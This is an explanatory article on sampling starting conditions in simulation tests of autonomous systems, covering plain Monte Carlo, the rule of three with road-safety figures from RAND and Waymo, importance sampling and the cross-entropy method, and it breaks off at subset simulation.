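# Sampling starting conditions in simulation tests so that rare, severe failures are found and counted

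## Why can a good average hide a severe failure?

Autonomous systems act for long stretches without a human deciding each move. Examples include self-driving cars, the units that steer aircraft away from collisions, walking robots, and language models that answer the public. Engineers test these systems largely in simulation. A simulator sets up a situation, the system acts in it, and the engineers record how the run ended. They repeat this thousands or millions of times with different situations, then usually report an average, such as the mean score or the share of runs that succeeded.

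Averages of this kind are a fair guide to ordinary performance but can be a very poor guide to disasters. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a 2026 article by the assurance company DNV, places the problem in the "tails", meaning unusual combinations of starting conditions, sensor noise and surroundings that seldom occur in normal operation but cause great harm when they do. A test that imitates normal operation uses most of its runs on other conditions.

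Testers can respond by changing where the simulated runs start. They can start more runs in dangerous situations and then correct the calculation so that the result still describes normal running (importance sampling). Or they can look for situations in which the system breaks, without measuring a failure rate (stress cases). Both methods take effort and can mislead, so it helps to know first how badly the ordinary method does and when it does well enough.

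### The trial, and what the tester controls

A trial is one simulated run of the system, from start to outcome. Its initial conditions are the starting state, the environment, and any parameters that stay fixed during the run, all of which the tester sets beforehand. For a car following another car, these might be the gap between the two, their speeds, and the grip of the road. Some combinations are common in real traffic, and others almost never occur. The nominal distribution, p(x), is the distribution of initial conditions x that the tester assumes for real operation.

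Plain Monte Carlo draws trials from the nominal distribution and averages the outcomes. If the tester records 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else, the average is the share of trials that failed. It estimates the failure probability, which is the probability that a trial drawn from the nominal distribution ends in failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) defines the same quantity as the expected value of a failure indicator under a model of the disturbances that the system will meet. This requires defining failure beforehand. One of the survey's examples of a failure is two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

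In DNV's car-following example, most combinations of distance and speed lead to no failure. Near the edge of safe operation, however, the cars collide if the leading car brakes suddenly. The initial conditions that lead to failure form the failure region, which may consist of several separate parts.

A tester controls only some of the randomness in a trial. They can set the wind at take-off, but not the gust that arrives four seconds into the flight or the random numbers that some controllers use to choose their moves. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) write the outcome of a trial as c(x, Z), where x is the initial conditions, Z is all the randomness in the system and environment that the experimenter neither sees nor controls, and c is 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. Because Z varies, the same starting condition can fail in one trial and pass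 in another. Each starting condition therefore has its own failure probability, f(x), which is the probability that c(x, Z) equals 1. The failure probability of the system is the average of f(x) over the nominal distribution.

Which factors belong to x and which to Z depends partly on the simulator. Corso and colleagues describe a set-up in which the tester can choose the disturbance at every time step, and those choices determine the run. If the tester can set each gust in advance, which nobody can do on a physical test track, the gusts belong to x instead of Z.

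### Two controllers

Suppose we are choosing the better of two controllers for the same robot. Controller A scores 95 in every trial. Controller B scores 96, except that it destroys the robot once in 100,000 trials, on average.

If destruction scores 0, B's true mean is 96 × 0.99999, or about 95.999, so B still has the higher mean. B is the better controller under this scoring rule because the rule counts a wrecked robot as a loss of 96 points, the score of one ordinary run.

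If destroying a robot now scores minus 10 million, the rare event lowers B's expected score by 100 points (10 million divided by 100,000), to about minus 4. A and B break even when destruction scores about minus 100,000, because B gains one point over A in each good run and has about 100,000 good runs for every robot it destroys. A is the better choice for anyone who thinks a destroyed robot is worse than that.

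Suppose the tester has adopted the severe score and runs 10,000 trials of B. The chance that none of them ends in destruction is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. In that case every trial scores 96, so the sample mean is 96 and B beats A again. The usual formula for the standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate) is based on the spread of the observed scores. Here they are all the same, so the formula gives zero and the result looks perfectly precise. In about 9% of such tests, exactly one trial ends in destruction and the sample mean is about minus 904. No test of this size can produce a mean near the true value of minus 4, even though the sample means would average minus 4 over endless repetitions of the test.

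A good average can mislead in two ways, which people often confuse. First, the score may penalise the failure too little. If destruction scores 0, running more trials would only confirm the average of 96 more firmly, so the tester has to change the score. Second, the score may be fine, but the sample may not contain the failure. A harsher penalty would then leave the average unchanged, because none of the sampled trials ended in destruction.

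Severity and rarity also make each other worse. Uesato and colleagues show this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample mean can stray. If the loss in a trial always lies between 0 and a, then

n ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

trials are enough to guarantee, with probability 1 − δ, that the true mean loss exceeds the sample mean by less than ε. For losses between 0 and 100, an accuracy of one point at 95% takes about 15,000 trials. Stretch the range to 10 million, and the same guarantee takes about 150 trillion, because the range enters as its square. The inequality covers the worst case, and B is not the worst case: about a billion trials would bring the standard error of its mean down to one point. To tell merely that B is worse than A is easier again, since the gap between the true means is 99 points, and some 400,000 trials give a standard error of about half that. But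 400,000 is still forty times the test that the tester actually ran.

The uncontrolled randomness should have its own symbol because a tester can try the dangerous starting conditions repeatedly and still see no failure. Suppose B destroys the robot only from one start in a thousand, perhaps a slick floor combined with a weak battery, and that from such a start it does so one time in a hundred, depending on noise that the tester cannot set. Multiplying the two rates gives B's overall rate of 1 in 100,000. A plain test of 10,000 trials will then include about ten dangerous starts, and B will come through all ten with a probability of about 0.99^10, which is again 90%.

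### How many trials are enough?

Write r for the failure probability. If the trials are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−nr), for small r.

The chance of seeing no failures depends mainly on nr, the expected number of failures in n trials when each trial fails with probability r. A test of 1/r trials produces one failure on average, but has about a 37% chance of producing none. That chance falls to about 14% with 2/r trials and about 5% with 3/r.

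The same formula shows which failure probabilities are implausible after n trials without a failure. Setting (1 − r)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three": after n failure-free trials, the upper bound on the failure probability at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The confidence level describes the procedure, meaning that if r were above 3/n, a run of n trials would be free of failures less than one time in twenty. The rule does not show whether r is close to 3/n or close to zero.

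For controller B, 10,000 clean trials give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the real rate. If destruction scores minus 10 million, the clean record is consistent with a true mean anywhere from about minus 2,900 to 96. A tester who reports "mean score 96, no failures in 10,000 trials" is therefore accurate, but the report doesn't show where in that range B's true mean lies.

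Estimating how often a failure happens takes many more trials than seeing it once. The plain Monte Carlo estimate of the failure rate r is k/n, where k is the number of failures in n trials, and its standard error is the square root of r(1 − r)/n. The relative error is the standard error divided by r, which is close to 1/√(nr) when r is small. A relative error of 10% therefore requires nr = 100, which means running about 100/r trials and seeing about 100 failures. Halving the relative error takes four times as many trials.

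The rate of 1 in 110,000 in the table below comes from a simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues trained for fewer than 300,000 trials to stand without falling.

| Failure probability | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one failure (3/r) | Trials for a relative error of 10% (100/r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (controller B) | 300,000 | 10 million |
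| 1 in 110,000 (the humanoid) | 330,000 | 11 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

To be 95% sure of seeing the humanoid fall at least once, a tester would need more trials than its entire training took, and a decent estimate of the fall rate would need more than thirty times as many. Corso and colleagues call random search for failures inefficient or even intractable when the failures are rare. The table also shows that improving a system makes its failure rate harder to measure, because a tenfold cut in the failure probability means that ten times as many trials are needed.

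### From a rate per trial to failures in service

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is small depends on how often the system runs. The expected number of failures in service is r × N, where N is the number of runs in service, or the exposure. Suppose an operator puts controller B into 1,000 robots and each makes ten runs a day. That makes 10,000 runs a day, as many as in the test that B passes nine times out of ten. On average, one robot would be destroyed every ten days, or about 36 a year.

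Suppose the operator will accept an expected m failures over N runs in service. The tolerable failure probability is then m/N, and by the rule of three, the tester needs 3N/m trials without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the system stays below it. If the operator will accept one expected failure, the test needs three times as many failure-free trials as there are runs in the entire service, or about 110 million for ten years of the robot fleet.

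Road deaths are a familiar example of a tiny rate that produces a large total because exposure is large. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites a figure from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that the average person drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime. At the 2025 rate, that much driving carries an expected 0.009 deaths, or less than one death per hundred lifetimes. Yet Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* puts the year's total at 36,640 deaths.

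In March 2026, Waymo said it was driving over 4 million miles a week. If a fleet driving that much matched the national death rate, we could expect about one death every 23 weeks. Doubling the fleet would halve that interval, even if the cars stayed the same.

### Road miles, 2016 to 2026

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to self-driving cars. Testers on public roads don't choose the initial conditions, which occur in traffic at their natural frequencies. Road testing therefore behaves like plain Monte Carlo sampling, with real cars instead of simulated trials.

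In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. They treated each mile as a trial with the same small chance of failure. US drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it did no worse. This figure comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

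A clean record is the favourable case. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the fleet must drive to estimate a death rate to within 20% either way at 95% confidence. The fleet would need to record 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. This is nearly the same as requiring a relative error of 10%, because a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side. They also observed that safety gets harder to measure as the vehicles improve.

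*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that the mileage estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all relied on the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate for low crash counts. It proposed a different method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection is sound in general but barely affects the two figures above. The 275 million miles come from an exact binomial formula, and Kalra and Paddock used the bell curve only for cases with more than 30 expected failures, such as the one with 96.

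Ten years on, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the RAND distance. Those miles don't complete the demonstration, because they include a death by RAND's definition. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and died after an oncoming car hit him and drove off. The account gives little sign that the Waymo vehicle drove badly, but RAND's benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so the rule of three no longer applies. With one failure in n trials, the 95% upper bound is about 4.7/n, compared with about 3/n for none. Over 271.3 million miles, this gives about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the national rate of 1.10.

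The comparison is also loose at the edges. The national rate covers all American roads, while Waymo's figures come from surface streets in five urban areas with no appreciable snow. The formula further assumes one unchanging system, and Waymo releases new versions of its software. The benchmark moves too: NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, and at that rate the clean distance would grow to about 303 million miles. (One quarter is a thin basis for a benchmark, of course.)

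The rarer an outcome is, the more miles it takes to measure. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. The most severe outcome it compares with human driving is "serious injury or worse". Its published reductions imply about 3 such crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58, and about 183 crashes with any reported injury, against 1,024 for human drivers. The relative error is about 7% for a count of 183 and nearly 60% for a count of 3, but 3 is so far below 58 that there is no real doubt that Waymo had fewer serious crashes. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected over the whole distance, so even zero deaths would only just have reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

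These are the company's own numbers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, published a separate study in July 2026. According to Clubic, the study covered 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes than human drivers have, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. These overall averages hide the result in Austin, where the robotaxis' crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

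According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down edge cases. The arithmetic supports a narrower criticism. Waymo's injury figures are strong evidence about injuries, but applying them to deaths requires assuming that a system that avoids common crashes also avoids rare fatal ones in about the same proportion. Injury counts can't test that assumption.

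### When plain Monte Carlo is enough

Plain Monte Carlo still has advantages. It requires no guess about where the failures lie, and its estimate is unbiased whatever the shape of the failure region. The trial numbers in the table don't depend on how many variables the initial conditions have. If the records are good enough, a tester who later thinks of a new kind of failure can count it in the same trials. When testers can run enough trials, there is a good case for using plain Monte Carlo alone.

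Plain random sampling is practical when failures are common enough. If a prototype falls over once in a hundred runs, estimating that rate with a relative error of 10% takes 10,000 trials. Kalra and Paddock made the same point about the milder outcomes on the road. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet without a failure could show with 95% confidence that its rates are no higher after about 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million miles for crashes.

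It is also practical when trials are short enough. On a thousand processors, eleven million trials take about three hours at one second each, about eight days at one minute each, and about fifteen months at one hour each. Running that many is infeasible if a physical machine has to run or a person has to supervise it, and Uesato and colleagues take those to be the dominant costs of testing in the real world.

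A tester can calculate before the first trial whether the budget allows enough trials. The highest acceptable failure probability is the number of failures that would be tolerable in service divided by the exposure, and the number of trials needed is 3 divided by that probability. If the budget covers only a tenth of those trials, a system exactly at the limit will finish the test without a failure about 74% of the time, and a system with three times that failure probability will do so about 41% of the time. A test with no failures therefore does little to distinguish the two systems.

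## How can deliberately biased trials give an unbiased failure rate?

Controller B destroys its robot only when the floor is slick and the battery is weak, and even then only one time in a hundred. If the tester sets up 5,000 of 10,000 trials with those conditions, about 50 trials will end in destruction. That is plenty to study, but a rate of 50 in 10,000 is 500 times B's true failure rate.

The tester can correct for this bias because its size is known. Dangerous starts make up one start in a thousand in real operation and one in two in the test, so they are 500 times as common in the test. If each destruction counts as 1/500 of a failure, 50 destructions in 10,000 trials give an estimated failure rate of 50 × (1/500) ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is correct. Importance sampling applies this correction to any distribution of starting conditions.

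The method comes from physics, where American scientists in the late 1940s were calculating how neutrons and gamma rays weaken as they pass through thick shields. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, found the idea in two papers of June 1949, one by Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation and one by Gerald Goertzel. They called it "quota sampling", which was confusing because statisticians already used that term for something else. Goertzel suggested the name "importance sampling", which appeared in print in 1950. The idea was not entirely new, because survey samplers in the social sciences had long drawn their units with probability proportional to size, as the statistician W. Edwards Deming pointed out.

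### The estimator and its proof

The tester draws initial conditions x₁, …, xₙ from a proposal distribution q, runs one trial from each, and records cᵢ = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each outcome then gets an importance weight, w(xᵢ) = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), and the estimate is the average of the weighted outcomes:

r̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ

To see that this is right on average, take a single trial. From a given start x it fails with probability f(x), so the expected value of its weighted outcome is w(x) f(x). Averaging over the starts that q produces gives

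E[w(X) c(X, Z)] = ∫ [p(x)/q(x)] f(x) q(x) dx = ∫ p(x) f(x) dx = r.

The proposal density cancels in the expected value of a weighted trial, which therefore equals the true failure rate. The mean of n weighted trials has the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased for any n. The uncontrolled randomness Z needs no weight because it follows the same distribution in the test as in operation. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cancellation to check sets of starting states that a simplified model has classified as safe.

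The cancellation works only where q(x) > 0. If q never produces some starts that occur in real operation and can fail, the expected value of the estimate is below r by the failure probability those starts contribute, so the error always makes the system look safer than it is. The condition for an unbiased estimate is therefore that q(x) > 0 wherever p(x) f(x) > 0. A tester rarely knows in advance where f is positive, so the cautious rule is to keep q positive wherever p is. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calls this rule a safe harbour.

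Unbiasedness is a weak property on its own. Even a very bad proposal distribution gives an unbiased estimate, but with higher variance than a good one.

### What makes the variance small

Since c is 0 or 1, c² equals c, and the variance of the estimate is

Var(r̂) = (1/n) [∫ p(x)² f(x)/q(x) dx − r²].

The integral looks opaque, but p²f/q is the same as p × f × w. Dividing the integral by r gives the average importance weight of the failures that would occur in real operation. Call it w̄. The relative error then satisfies

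(relative error)² = (1/n) (w̄/r − 1).

In plain Monte Carlo every weight is 1, so w̄ is 1 and a relative error of 10% takes about 100/r trials. A good proposal lowers w̄ by drawing the likely failures much more often than they occur in operation. In the half-and-half test of controller B, every failure has a weight of 0.002, so a 10% error takes 100 × (0.002/0.00001 − 1), or 19,900 trials, compared with 10 million in plain Monte Carlo.

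The formula also shows that a proposal can make the test less precise than plain Monte Carlo, which happens when w̄ exceeds 1. This can occur if q is tiny where failures are fairly likely, because the weights there are very large.

### A gust of wind

Suppose a drone meets one gust of wind per trial. Let X be the gust's strength, scaled so that its nominal distribution is the standard normal (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The drone crashes whenever X exceeds 4.5. The failure probability is about 3.4 in a million, so plain Monte Carlo needs about 29 million trials for a relative error of 10%.

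Now draw the gusts from a normal distribution with the same spread but centred on 4.5. About half of the trials will crash. The importance weight is the ratio of the two bell curves:

w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4.5)²/2) = exp(10.125 − 4.5x).

Three possible draws show how it behaves.

| Gust drawn | Crash? | Importance weight | Weighted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | No | 380 in a million | 0 |
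| 4.6 | Yes | 25.5 in a million | 25.5 in a million |
| 5.2 | Yes | 1.7 in a million | 1.7 in a million |

A gust of 4.6 is about 39,000 times as likely under the proposal as in real operation, so a crash at 4.6 counts as 1/39,000 of a crash. A gust of 5.2 is even rarer in operation, so a crash there counts for less. The gust of 4.0 has the largest weight in the table, but the drone survives it, so it adds nothing to the total. The average of the three weighted outcomes is about 9 in a million, which is the right order of magnitude, though three trials are too few to rely on.

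For the normal distribution, the integral in the variance is exactly e^20.25 times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 9, or about 7.03 × 10⁻¹¹. Dividing by r² gives w̄/r ≈ 6.09, so a relative error of 10% takes 100 × 5.09, or about 510 trials. Plain Monte Carlo would need nearly 58,000 times as many. The estimate will usually fall between 2.7 and 4.1 in a million. A plain test of 510 trials would have about a 0.2% chance of producing even one crash.

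The advantage of biased trials grows as the failure gets rarer. *Variance Reduction Methods II* (Haugh, 2004) sets the threshold at 20 instead of 4.5. At 20, a plain test would need more than 10⁸⁸ draws on average to see one failure, but a normal proposal centred on 20 needs about 2,400 trials for a relative error of 10%. With such a proposal, the number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the failure probability falls faster than exponentially.

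The rule of three doesn't carry over to weighted trials, because it assumes that every failure counts the same. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is no higher than

r̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and W is the largest value that a weighted outcome can take. In the gust example W is about 40 in a million, the weight of a crash at exactly 4.5. A typical run of 510 trials then gives an upper bound of about 5 in a million at 95% confidence. By the rule of three a plain test would need some 600,000 trials without a crash to reach the same bound, and it would have only about a 13% chance of getting through them. The low value of W does depend on knowing that gusts below 4.5 are harmless, because the weights rise without limit as the gusts get weaker.

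### The ideal proposal when the start decides the outcome

In the gust example, the initial conditions settle the outcome, so f(x) is either 0 or 1. How good could a proposal be in that case? The variance is zero if every trial returns the same weighted outcome, and since the estimate is unbiased, that outcome has to be r itself. Every draw must therefore fail, with p(x)/q(x) = r. Solving for q gives

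q*(x) = p(x)/r inside the failure region, and 0 outside it.

This distribution is the nominal one restricted to the failure region and divided by r so that it integrates to 1. It satisfies the support condition because it leaves out only starts that cannot fail. A single trial drawn from it would give the exact failure probability.

The tester cannot use q* directly, because the weight in each trial is r, the failure rate that the test is meant to find. The tester would also have to know which starts fail, and as Cao and Choe (2018) observe in *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, only running the simulator reveals that. Running plain trials and keeping only the failures would give samples from q*, but each sample would take 1/r trials on average, and the tester wanted to avoid running that many.

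Partial knowledge can bring a tester very close to the ideal. One proposal in Owen's slides samples only values above the threshold. Applied to the gust, it draws 4.5 plus an exponential random variable with mean 1/4.5, so every trial crashes. The weight is 3.55 in a million times exp(−(x − 4.5)²/2), which hardly varies because most of the draws fall just above 4.5. A single trial has a relative error of about 8%. A tester who knew the threshold that precisely would not need a simulator. In practice, the tester has to learn roughly where the failures are before choosing q, and the trials used for this should be included in the total number of trials.

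### Why the square root appears when outcomes are noisy

With a noisy system such as controller B, f(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The only part of the variance that depends on the proposal is the integral of p²f/q, so the best proposal is the one that makes this integral smallest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives

(∫ p√f dx)² = (∫ (p√f/√q) × √q dx)² ≤ ∫ p²f/q dx × ∫ q dx = ∫ p²f/q dx,

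where the last step uses the fact that q integrates to 1. The two sides are equal when p√f/√q is proportional to √q, which means that

q*(x) is proportional to p(x) √f(x).

Uesato and colleagues prove the result this way for outcomes of 0 and 1. A year earlier, in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, Chen and Choe (2017) had shown that for any numerical outcome, the best proposal is proportional to p times the square root of the mean squared outcome at x. This reduces to p√f when outcomes are 0 and 1. Uesato and colleagues nevertheless describe the general case as an open question.

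The proposal should draw starts in proportion to p × √f rather than p × f, the amount that each start contributes to the failure probability r. If one start always fails and an equally common start fails one time in a hundred, the second contributes a hundredth as much to r. But its trials nearly always return zero and only occasionally a failure, so it takes many of them to estimate even that small contribution. The square root gives the second start a tenth as many draws as the first, while p × f would give it a hundredth as many.

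The same conclusion follows from considering where one more trial would reduce the variance most. Each start adds p²f/q to the integral, so increasing q there reduces the integral at the rate p²f/q². If this rate were higher at one start than at another, shifting draws towards the first would lower the variance. The rates are therefore equal at the best proposal, so p²f/q² is constant and q is proportional to p√f.

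Suppose B has a second fault, a start that occurs once in 100,000 and always destroys the robot. Each fault now contributes 1 in 100,000 to the failure probability. A proposal proportional to p × f splits the trials evenly between the two faults and needs about 4,950 trials for a relative error of 10%. The square-root rule splits them ten to one in favor of the noisy fault and needs about 2,925 trials for the same error.

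Noise also sets a limit on what any choice of starts can achieve. The smallest possible variance is

(1/n) [(∫ p√f dx)² − r²],

which is zero only if every start either always fails or never does. With B's original fault alone, the best the tester can do is begin every trial with a slick floor and a weak battery. Ninety-nine in a hundred of those trials still end well, and a relative error of 10% still takes 9,900 of them. That is half as many as the half-and-half test needed, but a long way from one.

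The square root in p√f applies when each sampled start gets one trial. Cao and Choe consider running several trials from the same start and averaging the results. Their best proposal is proportional to p√(f(1 − f)/n + f²), where n is the total number of trials. When n = 1, this reduces to p√f. As n grows, the first term under the root shrinks toward zero and the proposal approaches p × f, because the repeated trials average out the noise. Cao and Choe's rule for allocating trials gives more repeats to starts that fail less often.

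### Parameters and disturbances at each step

If the simulator allows it, the tester can also control some of the noise by biasing the fixed parameters and the disturbances during the run, as long as the weight accounts for every change.

Uncertain parameters are easy to include. Dietrich and colleagues treat each one as a state variable that never changes, so its value is part of the initial conditions. If the starting state s and the parameter θ are independent, the weight is the product of two ratios, p(s)/q(s) and p(θ)/q(θ). Otherwise, the second ratio becomes p(θ | s)/q(θ | s).

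For disturbances that the simulator redraws at each time step, the weight gains one ratio per step:

w = [p(x)/q(x)] × ∏ [p(dₜ | hₜ)/q(dₜ | hₜ)],

where dₜ is the disturbance at step t and hₜ is everything that has happened up to then. The reason is that the probability density of a whole run is itself a product. It contains a factor for the start, a factor for each disturbance given the past, and factors for any randomness inside the system. The last group is identical in the test and in operation, so it cancels. A disturbance that the tester leaves alone contributes a ratio of 1.

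Suppose the drone meets 25 independent gusts in each trial, all standard normal, and crashes if their sum exceeds 22.5. The sum has a standard deviation of 5, so the failure probability is again 3.4 in a million. The tester shifts the mean of every gust by 0.9. Gust dₜ then contributes the ratio exp(0.405 − 0.9dₜ), and the product of the 25 ratios is exp(10.125 − 0.9 Σdₜ). If x is the sum divided by 5, this equals the weight from the single gust, so the tester again needs about 510 trials.

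The problem therefore comes from biasing variables that have little to do with the failure, rather than from long runs themselves. Shifting ten irrelevant gusts by 0.9 as well would multiply w̄ by about 3,300.

Owen gives an example with unequal parts, a software project of ten tasks whose durations are random. The project takes about 18 days on average, and Owen estimates how often it takes more than 70. The weight is a product of ten ratios, one for each task. Owen found that it worked to quadruple the mean durations of only the four tasks on the critical path (the chain in which any delay holds up the whole project). With 200,000 simulated projects, the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000 with a relative error of about 1%, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than it would have been with plain Monte Carlo.

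In some simulators, it is also not feasible to bias every disturbance. Cao and Choe test a wind-turbine model that uses more than eight million random variables in each run to create the wind field. It makes sense to leave nearly all of them in Z and accept the noise.

### When the weights have an unknown constant

So far the tester has been able to compute p(x)/q(x) exactly, but they can't when they know p only up to a constant factor. In one of Uesato and colleagues' simulations, a generator draws random race tracks and discards any track that crosses itself. The density of a surviving track is its density before discarding divided by the probability that a track survives, which has no simple formula.

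The self-normalised estimator deals with this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

r̃ = Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

Any unknown constant appears in both sums and cancels. Unlike the ordinary estimator, this one is biased, because it is a ratio of two random quantities. The bias is of order 1/n, so it shrinks faster than the standard error (*Origins of the Asymptotic Bias of SNIS*, 2026). The support condition is also stricter, because q must be positive wherever p is, including at starts that never fail. Otherwise the denominator will not converge to the right value (Owen, *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, 2025). The ideal proposal for the ordinary estimator breaks this rule by sampling only starts that fail. The two sums are then identical, and the estimated failure probability is 1 whatever the true value.

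Even the best proposal for the self-normalised estimator leaves some variance. When the starting conditions determine the outcome, that proposal is proportional to p(x)|c(x) − r| and puts half of the draws inside the failure region and half outside. The relative error for a rare failure is then about 2/√n, so a relative error of 10% takes at least about 400 trials, however much the tester knows.

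A proposal that works well for the ordinary estimator can work very badly for the self-normalised one. The proposal centred on gusts of 4.5 gave the ordinary estimator a relative error of 10% in 510 trials. But almost all real gusts lie within 3 of zero, where this proposal rarely draws. The average weight in 510 draws will therefore typically be far below its true mean of 1, which makes the self-normalised estimate far too high. According to the self-normalised estimator's variance formula, the tester would need about 62 billion trials for a relative error of 10%, about 2,000 times as many as with plain Monte Carlo.

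To fix this, Owen rewrites the ratio as an equation to solve for r, and uses one proposal for outcomes above r and another for those below it. In principle, this can bring the variance as close to zero as the ordinary estimator can.

In simulation, it is often easier to estimate the weights' missing constant separately, because drawing a start takes almost no computation compared with running a trial from it. Uesato and colleagues build their proposal by accepting or rejecting nominal draws, so the only unknown constant in their weights is an average over nominal starts. They estimate this average without running the system, using far more starts than they have trials, and then apply the ordinary estimator.

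## How is a sampling distribution chosen before the failures are known?

The proposal centred on gusts of 4.5 worked well because the tester already knew which gusts crash the drone. In most tests, the tester is still looking for the failure region, but a good proposal has to draw most of its starts from that region. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*.

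The usual method is to start from a poor proposal and improve it in stages, using the trials run so far. Nearly all the early trials will be harmless, so progress depends on what the tester can learn from them. Many simulators return a graded result that shows how close a trial came to failure. For example, a trial in which two aircraft pass 600 feet apart is closer to failure than one in which they pass three miles apart, though neither is a failure. We call any such measure the danger score, s(x), and say that a trial fails when s(x) reaches a threshold γ. Other trials return only "pass" or "fail", so the tester can't tell which harmless trials came closer to failure and needs a different method.

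### Refitting the proposal to the worst trials

The cross-entropy method uses the danger score to move the proposal towards failure before any trial has failed. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, set out each round in four steps, which come to the following if the tester keeps the worst tenth of the trials:

1. Draw starts from the current proposal, run a trial from each, and compute the importance weights.
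2. Sort the trials by danger score.
3. Set a temporary threshold at the score that the worst tenth of the trials reach, or at γ if that is lower.
4. Refit the proposal to the trials at or above the temporary threshold, counting each trial by its weight.

The tester repeats the round until the temporary threshold has reached γ, then estimates the failure probability from weighted trials in the ordinary way.

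In step 4, the tester chooses the parameters θ of the proposal that maximise

Σ w(xᵢ) log q_θ(xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the trials that the tester kept. This is a weighted version of maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a distribution to data. The weights make the result fit the dangerous starts as they occur in real operation, rather than as the biased test produced them. Once the threshold is γ, the target of the fit is the ideal proposal itself. The method's name comes from the cross-entropy, the average of −log q_θ over that target, which is lowest when q_θ fits best.

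For a bell curve with a fixed spread, the refitted centre is simply the weighted mean of the starts that the tester kept. Take the drone again, and suppose that the tester doesn't know the figure of 4.5 but can measure how far each gust tilts the drone. With many trials per round, the centre moves like this:

| Round | Centre of the proposal | Temporary threshold (gust) | Centre after refitting |
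|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.5 | 4.70 |

With 1,000 trials a round, the search takes 3,000 trials. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes about 510 more, the same as for a proposal centred on 4.5. The whole test takes about 3,500 trials, compared with 29 million for plain Monte Carlo.

The tester still has to choose the family of distributions, and a poor choice can ruin the estimate. Suppose the tester refits the spread as well as the centre. Real gusts above 4.5 have a standard deviation of only about 0.2, and a bell curve that narrow almost never produces a gust of 6. The weights then grow so fast with gust strength that the variance of the estimate is infinite. A different problem arises if the drone crashes in strong gusts from either side. The worst tenth of the first round then contains gusts of both signs, so their mean is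 close to zero and the centre hardly moves. A mixture of two bell curves would cover both sides, but the tester would have to suspect beforehand that gusts from both sides cause crashes.

### Multiplying easier probabilities

Subset simulation, also called multilevel splitting, uses the danger score without fitting a proposal. The tester sets a ladder of thresholds γ₁ < γ₂ < … < γ and writes the failure probability as a product:

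r = P(s ≥ γ₁) × P(s ≥ γ₂ given s ≥ γ₁) × … × P(s ≥ γ given that s reached the threshold before it).

If six factors are each one in ten, their product is one in a million, and a thousand trials are plenty to estimate each factor.

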